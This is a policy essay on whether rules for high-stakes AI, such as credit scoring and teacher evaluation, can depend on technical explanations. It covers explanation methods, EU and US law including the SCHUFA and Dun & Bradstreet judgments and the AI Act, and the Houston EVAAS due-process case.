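# Can Policy Rely on Technical Explainability for AI in High-Stakes Roles?

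## What explaining an AI system means and what policy wants from it

Explainability is the extent to which people can account for an AI system's outputs. It became a legal issue because so many AI systems now learn their behaviour from data, which leaves no readable record of why a given input leads to a given output. Banks use such systems to score borrowers, hospitals to read scans, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Lawmakers and regulators have often responded by asking for explanations, on the assumption that someone can supply them and that people can then check, trust or challenge the system. How far these assumptions hold is disputed.

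Suppose a bank turns down a woman's loan application. A clerk typed in her income, date of birth and address. A scoring model trained on earlier borrowers' repayment records returned 0.794, and a loan officer who knows that high values mean high risk said no. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) works through a similar loan system, using a list of roles from *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) by Tomsett, Braines and colleagues. Tomsett and colleagues thought it pointless to ask whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom.

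The applicant wants reasons for the decision. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, uses the similar case of a refused credit card to argue that people who ask "why?" here want a justification, not just a causal story, so that they can tell whether the bank used the wrong criteria. The applicant may also want to act on the answer. If the bank has her income wrong, she can correct it. If the data are right but the model weighs them badly, her complaint is about the model instead. *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports an experiment that relies on this distinction. If the decision was sound, she may want to know what to change before she applies again. None of this requires her to know how the model represents income internally.

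The loan officer needs help judging what a score of 0.794 means and whether this is one of the cases where the model goes wrong. Zednik gives the example of a clerk who enters a date of birth with the day first when the system expects the year first, which produces a meaningless score. An explanation showing that the date of birth drove the result could lead the officer to the error.

The bank's supervisor needs assurance about the model's behaviour across all borrowers, rather than about this one applicant. For instance, the supervisor needs to know whether the model has learned to link a foreign place of birth with high risk, or whether it underprices risk in a way that will eventually hurt the bank. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) is a paper by staff of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. It separates two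 kinds of explanation along these lines. A local explanation identifies the inputs behind one output, and mostly concerns customers. A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall, and mostly concerns developers, validators and regulators.

These purposes can conflict. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that regulators and auditors may need a degree of formality that clashes with the simplicity end-users want. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a lender may not want applicants to understand the model well enough to game it. In a 2020 study that Jessica Newman describes in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, most of the 20 organisations using explanation tools used them internally, as "sanity checks" for their own technical staff. So a bank could meet a duty that only requires "explainable AI" with a tool that helps its engineers but not the applicant, the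 officer or the supervisor.

### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when the people who must judge it cannot tell why it produces its outputs. Zednik, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, treats opacity as a relation between a system and a person at a given time, so the same model can be clear to its developer and opaque to an applicant. The usual account of the causes, which goes back to the researcher Jenna Burrell, lists secrecy, lack of expertise, and the scale and form of the model itself. The differences matter for policy because disclosure, the remedy regulators know best, works much better against some of these causes than others.

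Opacity that comes from secrecy is technically easy to fix by forcing disclosure. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed its use in sentencing, with written warnings, although trade-secret protection kept the court from verifying the method. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model, and Rost holds that any reviewer with statistical training could assess its reasoning if given access. Sometimes a bank lacks full knowledge of the AI it uses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a UK survey in which half of the responding firms said they only partly understood their AI because third parties had supplied the models. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* adds that institutions sometimes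 plead complexity to avoid answering for choices that benefit them.

Disclosure can partly overcome a lack of expertise. If the bank sent our applicant the model's source code, she probably wouldn't understand it, but an auditor or an ombudsman's technical staff might, and could act on her behalf. Disclosure therefore helps in this case only if someone competent receives the material and has a reason to read it, which is partly why Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want regulators to invest in training their own staff.

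Disclosure mostly fails to explain how large neural networks reach decisions. Developers choose a network's architecture and learning procedure, but the learning procedure sets the values of its parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it does. Anyone with access can look up these values, but this helps very little because the parameters interact in nonlinear ways and a large language model has billions of them. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) argues that even experts with the source code, architecture, trained parameters and all the data may still find it difficult or impossible to see how these combine into a decision.

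*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) classes language models, and any other system based on neural networks, as opaque both in practice and in principle. Zednik argues more carefully that what a person cannot possibly know depends on that person's time, money and computing power. Better analytic techniques should therefore reduce what is impossible to know, even if some systems stay opaque under the best techniques. Zednik's account seems better for policy because it lets research test whether opacity is permanent. It also leaves disclosure a role, though a smaller one, because outside researchers cannot study the inside of a model they cannot obtain.

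### Two words with swapped meanings

Policy documents rely on the terms explainability and interpretability but differ on which is which. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which people can explain a model's output to a human, such as why it recommended refusing a loan. They define interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it reached that recommendation. By these definitions, an interpretable model is always explainable, but people may be able to roughly explain a model whose inner workings they can't understand.

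The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the terms the other way round. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), explainability concerns "how" and interpretability concerns "why", including what the output means to the user. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) gives the reasoning behind this distinction, which is sound and comes from decades of experimental psychology. One of its examples is a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

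The BIS paper acknowledges the clash in a footnote, and NIST is revising its framework. In the meantime, a lender's duty to use an "interpretable" model would mean very different things under the two definitions. Under NIST's, the lender would have to give the applicant a meaningful account of her score, while under the BIS definition it would have to use a model whose workings a person can follow. *Explainable AI Policy*, which argues against relying on after-the-fact explanations, says that the whole family of related terms frustrates and confuses policy. The BIS usage is more useful for legal questions because it distinguishes a model that people can read from one that somebody has to explain to them. Even then, whether a model is explainable seldom has a plain yes-or-no answer, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect a supervisor to conclude something like "yes, to a certain extent".

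### Four kinds of technical explanation

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough in form that a person can follow how it reaches each output. A decision tree is one: the officer starts at the top, answers a series of if-then questions about the applicant, and arrives at the decision. Another is the generalised additive model, which in its basic form computes a score as

score = baseline + f(income) + g(debt) + h(missed payments)

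where f, g and h are curves that anyone can plot and inspect one at a time. The form alone is no guarantee, though. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can hold only about seven rules in mind at once, and a tree with four hundred branches is readable in name only.

Post-hoc methods explain a model's output afterwards, without changing the model. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a score among the inputs. If the average applicant scores 0.40, SHAP might show that our applicant's debts added 0.25, her missed payments added 0.20 and her income subtracted 0.056, for a score of 0.794. In principle, it finds each share by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change from each input. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) creates many slightly altered copies of her application, runs the model on them, and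 fits a simple model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. Broniatowski reproduces a well-known LIME result in which a classifier had labelled a husky a wolf because of snow in the background. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, the bank would have made the loan if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. All three methods describe the model from outside, and researchers dispute how faithful they are, meaning how well they match what the model did.

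Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's computation itself, whereas SHAP and LIME provide a simpler description alongside it. A neural network turns its input into a series of long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers search these for patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as a concept or a step in a calculation. They can then test a guess by suppressing or amplifying the pattern and checking whether the output changes as predicted. *The Open Box Fallacy* (2026) accepts that this research can expose internal structure relevant to safety and reveal ways a model fails, but denies that it answers whether to deploy the model.

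The fourth kind is the reasoning text that many language models write before they answer. If the bank had a language model assess the application, the model might write that her debts are high for her income, that she missed two payments last year, and that the bank should therefore decline. This looks like a loan officer's memo, and it is the only one of the four kinds that comes in ordinary prose without further work. But the model generates this text the way it generates all its text, piece by piece and usually with an element of chance, so a second run on the same file may give different reasons. The procedure also does not guarantee that the written steps determined the answer.

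### When a rule relies on explanation

Many rules mention explanation, but far fewer rely on it. A rule relies on explainability if its protection fails when the explanation is missing or false. US credit law is a clear example. The regulation that Broniatowski quotes requires a lender that refuses credit to disclose the principal reasons and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender gives no reasons, or reasons that do not match what the model did, the applicant cannot spot discrimination or correct a mistake, and this rule provides no other protection.

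Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates prohibits banks from considering a third-party model fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. If a bank has no explanation of a model, customers are not harmed, because the bank may not use it. But a false explanation can harm them, because a bank that wrongly believes it understands the model will go ahead and use it. How well strict rules of this type work therefore depends on how good the methods are for telling true explanations from false but plausible ones.

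In its 2025 guidance, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors says insurers should explain outcomes meaningfully and may restrict themselves to simple models. Where a highly complex system cannot reach the desired level of explainability, the guidance points insurers to other measures, such as guardrails and human oversight. US and Japanese banking guidance is similarly flexible about models bought from vendors. US banks may rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis (varying the inputs to see how the output changes), and Japanese banks may validate with the best information available. How well these substitutes work is open to question, but they leave some protection in place when a model cannot be adequately explained.

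Four broad positions have formed on how much should hang on explanation in high-stakes uses:

- Some would make explanation a condition of use, usually for the sake of the people affected, though *Accuracy is not all you need!* argues that decision-makers need it too.
- Others, among whom the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best known, want high-stakes decisions to rest on inherently interpretable models, so that nobody has to trust a second model's account of the first.
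- A third group would judge a system by its results, and ask whether validation shows that it performs well enough for its intended use, whether or not anyone knows why.
- The remaining position is to expect opacity to last and to write rules around it, with compensating safeguards such as limits on use, automatic halts and liability for harm.

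## What the law now requires to be explained

Existing legal duties to explain automated decisions differ in who must explain, who receives the explanation, and whether a firm could comply without knowing why its model produced a particular output. The two most important European judgments both concern credit scores, so this section starts with lending.

### The GDPR and who has to explain a score

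Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan. Firms may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the firm must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

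The GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in a recital, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation but isn't binding. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes a disagreement among scholars over whether the GDPR gives people a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed. Some national courts took a narrow view. An appeal court in Amsterdam, for example, required disclosure only of the weights a system gave each factor across all cases, not the reasons for the individual result.

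It was also unclear who had to explain. Banks often buy credit scores from agencies, and the German agency SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the banks made the decisions. If so, nobody would have to explain the score to the applicant, because the bank didn't calculate it and the agency didn't refuse the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected this argument in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judgment left open how much the agency then has to tell the applicant, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

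### What counts as meaningful information

The CJEU answered this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) found that she was not creditworthy. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic. D&B replied that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had. An Austrian court ruled against D&B in 2019, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had already done enough.

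D&B had told CK very little, and what it told her seems to have been wrong. It said that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. A second Austrian court therefore wanted to know whether she had a right to check an explanation as well as to receive one. An expert whom that court appointed thought D&B should hand over the following:

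- the personal data it had used as factors
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which it gave different data the same value
- a list of other scores that it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the rest.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the system works and its result, because people who don't understand the reasons for a decision can't properly contest it. D&B had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise form that she could easily understand. Sending her the algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise or intelligible to her. The Court added that the complexity of a firm's system does not excuse it from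 this duty.

The judgment suggests one kind of explanation that the Austrian court could accept as sufficiently clear, a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like telling our applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. A lender can find such an answer by changing the income and running the model again, which requires access to the model but no understanding of its inner workings.

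A counterfactual alone may not always describe the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied. Suppose our applicant would have got the loan with a higher income, but the model also counted her place of birth against her. The statement about her income would be true, but it would leave out the role of her birthplace, which is what she most needed to know. The Court mentioned the counterfactual as one possibility, and it separately required D&B to explain the gap between the favourable score it sent CK and the assessment that lost her the contract.

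The Court ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. A firm that claims secrecy must now give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person gets to see. Because that body can appoint experts, it can also compare the explanation with the real system. CK has no such power. If a firm gives her a plausible but false explanation and doesn't claim secrecy, she has to notice the problem and persuade an authority to use its general powers of inspection. In her case the falsehood was easy to notice because the explanation implied that the operator should have accepted her.

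### Consumer credit since November 2026

Article 22 has a gap even after *SCHUFA*. If a loan officer really weighs the score against other information, the decision isn't based solely on automated processing, and the lender may owe no explanation under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, closes much of this gap for consumer loans. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

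Górski finds the content of this right "anything but clear". "Logic" could mean only the fact that the lender used an AI system, a list of the main inputs, or the formulas that turned those inputs into a score. Górski treats the GDPR as an important guide to the right's meaning because its wording is similar. If national courts agree, the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* will probably apply here too, and a lender will have to describe what its system actually did with the applicant's data.

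Górski also argues that technical output is the wrong thing to give a consumer. A refusal should set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual terms, and the argument leading to the decision. Judges aren't expected to explain a ruling by describing their brain activity, but a judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert decided the case. Likewise, a bank should not be able to say only that the score was too low.

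This is a good description of what a useful refusal letter would contain. But a bank could write a well-argued letter that had little to do with how its model scored the applicant, since people can often find respectable reasons for a result afterwards. If our applicant's missed payments would have justified a refusal but her place of birth drove the score, a letter about missed payments would be persuasive and hide the discrimination. Górski's standard therefore works better as an addition to a faithful account of the model than as a substitute for one.

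The directive also protects borrowers in a way that requires no explanation. Lenders must assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances, and only as much as is necessary and proportionate. A supervisor can check much of this from a list of the model's inputs.

### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The EU AI Act separates providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, who use it. Most of its duties to explain require providers of high-risk systems to inform deployers or regulators rather than the public. Article 11 requires technical documentation. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) summarises this documentation as covering the system's design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability.

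Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that set out its capabilities and limitations. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it in use can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Under these articles, the loan officer should know what a score of 0.794 means and when to distrust it, but the applicant gets nothing directly.

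A provider could do much of this without insight into the model. Test results can show that the system makes more errors on applicants with short credit histories, and the instructions can warn the officer about them. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Interpreting a particular score correctly is harder, because a table of average error rates won't reveal that a mistyped date of birth produced the 0.794. Providers that supply explanations of individual scores also need to say how far the officer can trust them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a short card to each explanation that describes the explanation's meaning and limits, partly to help meet Article 13.

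Article 86 is the only provision of the Act that gives affected people a direct right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk system in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring and credit scoring. It excludes critical infrastructure (point 2 of the Annex). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human takes a real part.

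Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation, according to the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website. Górski concludes that it has no role in credit scoring, where the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. It should matter more in areas such as hiring, if a manager makes the final choice and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't apply.

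The consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) says that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Whether explanations do help people win is an empirical question, but the article's wording is compatible with explanations that offer much less. An employer could tell a rejected applicant that a system ranked the applicants, a manager interviewed the top ten and she came fourteenth. This describes the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but doesn't explain why the system ranked her fourteenth.

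### Which AI Act duties moved

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 11, 13 and 14. The sections were postponed because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. For those products, the European Commission can limit Articles 13 and 14 where the safety laws give at least equivalent protection.

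Article 86 was not postponed. It is in Chapter IX, which the postponement doesn't cover, and the amendments change nothing between Articles 77 and 95. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general application date also stayed the same. On paper, people have therefore had a right to an explanation under the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

People seeking an explanation under Article 86 may have to wait. The rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are in Section 1, which has been postponed, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the view that Article 86 will in practice follow the high-risk timetable to December 2027. The opposing argument is that Article 86 refers directly to the systems in Annex III, and that Annex already exists. A rejected job applicant who relied on the article today would first have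 to ask a court to settle this question.

Many high-risk systems may remain exempt from the Act even after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in use by then are covered only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Operators include deployers, and according to a recital, the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale. On a literal reading, an employer could install a hiring system in 2029 and owe rejected applicants no explanation under Article 86, because the same model had been on sale since 2026. Systems for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The GDPR has no such exemption for older systems.

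### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

If a provider or deployer does need a technical explanation, the Act doesn't tell it which method to use. Sovrano and colleagues tried to rank the options. From 30 surveys that together covered more than a hundred methods, they picked out the most widely discussed and ended up with ten, including SHAP, LIME and a counterfactual method called DiCE. They rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties, which fall into three groups:

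- faithfulness to the model
- robustness, which includes whether similar cases get similar explanations
- complexity, meaning how brief or how detailed the explanation is.

A legal expert among the three decided which properties each article requires. For Article 86, explanations have to be faithful, stable and brief, and must concern one particular decision. A mandatory property counts fully towards a method's score, a preferable one at 0.75 and a partly required one at 0.5. The score for an article is the plain average of the three groups. SHAP, for example, gets 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for complexity under Article 86, so

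score = (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.80

This put SHAP first. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, came second with 0.68, and RuleSHAP, a rule-based relative of SHAP, came third with 0.67. SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84, and for Article 11, with 0.76.

These numbers are much less reliable than they look. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the three researchers then revised every one in light of published work. They didn't run the ten methods on a common set of loan applications or show the results to any applicants. They say that the ratings only compare the ten methods with each other and that a high score doesn't prove compliance.

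The researchers tested whether the ranking depends on the legal weights, and it held when the weights changed by up to 0.2. But they didn't vary the ratings, which are more doubtful. SHAP's two perfect marks for faithfulness apply to exact calculation, and the researchers acknowledge that approximate versions can be less faithful. If both marks fell from 5 to 3, SHAP's score for Article 86 would drop to 0.67 and Anchors would rank first.

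The ratings for DiCE are relevant to the Court's suggestion in CK's case. DiCE gets 5 for mentioning only factors that matter, but 1 for stability, because separate runs can produce different counterfactuals. A lender using it might tell our applicant on Monday to raise her income and on Tuesday to pay off her credit card. Both answers could be true of the model, but she would reasonably wonder which was the reason for her refusal.

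### The United States and Canada

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require them to state the principal reasons accurately. A lender can either send the reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score, but it can give a reason as brief as "length of residence" without explaining how or why that factor counted against her.

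The regulation's official commentary still reflects the points-based scorecards that lenders used when it was drafted. One method it accepts is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. This is easy with a scorecard, which adds up separate points for each factor. A neural network doesn't produce separate points, so the lender needs a further method, such as SHAP, and the reasons in the letter are only as accurate as that method.

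The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, stated in a 2022 circular that lenders can't use an algorithm's complexity as an excuse for failing to give specific reasons. The duty to give those reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circular. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, including its appendix on compliance (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

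The OCC did this as part of a joint effort with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to replace the guidance on model risk that US banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve called the old guidance SR 11-7 and calls the new version SR 26-2. The cover letter to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach as risk-based and mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance covers models that banks buy from vendors as well as those they build.

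Validation under SR 26-2 includes checking whether a model is conceptually sound and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The first check requires some understanding of the model, but a bank could do the second even if nobody understood it. The guidance requires neither check. The OCC states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply.

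SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", though it still covers ordinary scoring models. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds. If a bank used a language model to assess loan applications, SR 26-2 would not cover the model, but the older law would still require the bank to give refused applicants the actual reasons.

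Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, will treat AI and machine-learning methods as models under its Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. Institutions will have to keep a list of their models, rate the risk of each one, and match the amount of review and monitoring to the rating. Explainability is one factor they should consider, but the guideline sets no fixed level that a model must reach before they can use it.

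### Which rules rely on technical explanation

The rules fall into three groups, based on what a firm needs in order to comply when a model's output determines or nearly determines the decision.

| Rule | Who owes what to whom | Position in December 2026 | What compliance needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Firm that makes the decision or the decisive score explains it to the person affected | In force | Technical explanation |
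| Consumer Credit Directive Article 18(8) | Lender explains the assessment to the consumer | In force since 20 November | Technical explanation, if courts follow the GDPR |
| US Regulation B | Lender gives reasons to the refused applicant | In force | Technical explanation of which factors counted |
| AI Act Articles 13 and 14 | Provider equips the deployer and its overseers | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Some technical explanation, plus test results and controls |
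| AI Act Article 86 | Deployer explains the decision to the person affected | In force, with doubtful reach | Reasons for the decision |
| GDPR Article 22 | Firm offers human review to the person affected | In force | Neither |
| SR 26-2 | Bank manages its own model risk | Not enforceable | Neither |
| Guideline E-23 | Institution manages model risk under supervision | From May 2027 | Neither, as a fixed condition |

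When a loan officer makes the decision, Regulation B is one of the rules that require only reasons, because the officer can report them. But when a model makes the decision, the only true reasons are facts about the model, which the lender has to find out. Article 86 could also come to require facts about the model. If an employer rejects everyone below a certain score without further thought, a court might well hold that the main elements of the decision are whatever produced the score. Sovrano and colleagues already read the article this way, since they treat faithfulness as mandatory.

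A human reviewer under Article 22 can look at the applicant's file and decide afresh without an explanation of the original decision. But the CJEU read Article 15(1)(h) broadly because, in its view, the right to contest a decision doesn't fully serve its purpose if the person doesn't know the reasons.

Lenders' duties to individual applicants depend the most on technical explanation, while the rules on model risk let banks rely much more on testing. A US bank could therefore validate a scoring model to its supervisor's satisfaction and still be unable to write a lawful refusal letter.

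## The case for making explanation a condition of use

In 2018, a UK House of Lords committee concluded that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life "unless it can generate a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks. It also wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems in areas such as law, medicine and finance, even if these were less accurate. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues quote these conclusions to argue against them in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018).

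Most existing laws tell a firm what it has to explain once it uses a system. The same is true of a Colorado statute that, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, will require explanations of consequential decisions from January 2027. The Lords committee's rule would settle whether the firm may use the system at all. The arguments for such a rule share a form:

1. A system should hold a high-stakes role only if people can plan around its decisions, challenge them, hold someone responsible for them, or foresee when they will go wrong.
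2. People can't do this unless someone can explain the system.
3. So a system that nobody can explain should not hold a high-stakes role.

The moral argument concerns planning and self-defence, the legal argument concerns challenging power, the accountability argument concerns responsibility, and the safety argument concerns foreseeing failure. Few people would reject the first premise in any version. The second premise is harder to defend, partly because "explain" can mean either giving reasons that justify a decision or finding what inside the model caused it.

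### Knowing the rules in order to plan and object

In 2009, Washington, D.C. began rating its teachers with IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model, and used the scores to help decide whom to fire. Teachers couldn't find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could defend judging its staff by a measure it couldn't explain. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares such teachers with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge or the rules. Because he didn't know them, he could neither avoid punishment by obeying the rules nor contest the verdict.

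Vredenburgh calls what Josef K. lacks informed self-advocacy. It includes having a say in what the rules are, adjusting one's behaviour to meet them, and getting mistakes corrected. Her argument has four premises:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they can't realistically avoid an institution that has power over them.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
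4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

If all four premises are true, people have a right to explanation. She expects critics to attack the fourth. They could argue that a simple explanation may be too crude to help anyone, that only experts can use a detailed one, and that tailoring explanations to every individual would cost institutions too much. Her solution is to require only a high-level account of the rules and to give people free help from experts, such as caseworkers, in applying it to their case.

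An Australian welfare system shows that a high-level explanation can be enough. The system looked for overpayments by assuming that people earned their income evenly across the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without detailed information about their own notices.

Under Vredenburgh's proposal, the bank would have to tell our loan applicant the relevant rule, for example that it prefers borrowers with low debts relative to their income, and its main reasons for having that rule. It would also have to give her some general information about what helps people meet the rule and repay their loans.

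Her right is narrower than the Lords committee's rule. It excludes opaque procedures when the stakes are high, the institution allocates harms or entitlements, and people have no chance to learn how to follow the rules. For other benefits, such as a particular job, a more abstract explanation may be enough. She also lets institutions decide with a complex model and explain the decisions with a simpler one that approximates it. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because she agrees that false explanations are useless or harmful. If no simple model approximates the complex one well enough, the right to explanation becomes a reason not to use the complex one.

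Some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. Taylor's *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (2023) argues that explanations that would serve the purposes people want them for are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Karlan and Kugelberg's *No right to an explanation* (2025) argues that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. A supporter of the Lords committee's rule could agree that the explanation is impossible to get and conclude that the system must not be used. The two sides would then disagree about whether good outcomes can make up for not knowing the rules, and it is hard to see how they could for someone who has to plan her life around those rules.

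### What the Houston court decided

The legal argument starts from the idea that whoever has power over people owes them reasons. Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* argues that people must generally be able to know how power governs them, and challenge it if necessary. Opaque systems can make this impossible. *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* is a useful test of how far a court will accept this argument. The following account relies on the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas.

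From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS. In general, EVAAS compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average. The teacher's rating then depended on

index = EVAAS score / standard error of that score

An index below -2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and told some teachers it was ending their contracts because of their scores.

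SAS kept its code secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district didn't check the scores it received. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores, despite having much more access than any teacher. Even if a teacher found a mistake, the district wouldn't promptly correct her score. To do so, it would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could have changed every other teacher's score.

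The union and a group of teachers sued under the Fourteenth Amendment, which prohibits states from taking away a person's life, liberty or property without due process. The district asked for summary judgment, meaning a ruling in its favour without a trial. In May 2017, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith ruled on four claims:

- **Procedural due process:** The teachers said they lacked the information to challenge a dismissal based on their scores. The judge let this claim go ahead.
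- **Rationality:** The teachers said the scores had no rational connection to the goal of having effective teachers. The district won, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".
- **Vagueness:** The district won, because teachers knew in general terms how the system worked and that a low score could cost them their jobs.
- **Equal protection:** The district won this claim as well.

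On the first claim, Judge Smith followed a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers whom the Federal Aviation Administration had dismissed for using drugs. The controllers couldn't have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed, and the appeal court held that this had denied them due process. Smith agreed that the teachers similarly needed an opportunity to test their scores. He didn't think SAS had to give up its trade secrets, but he thought that if secret algorithms were incompatible with due process, the proper remedy was to overturn the district's policy.

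The ruling allowed the procedural claim to go to trial but did not finally decide whether the system was unconstitutional, and the two sides settled that October. According to the union's press release, which Ravitch (2017) republished, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers can't independently test or challenge. The AFT, the national teachers' union, expected this to end such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

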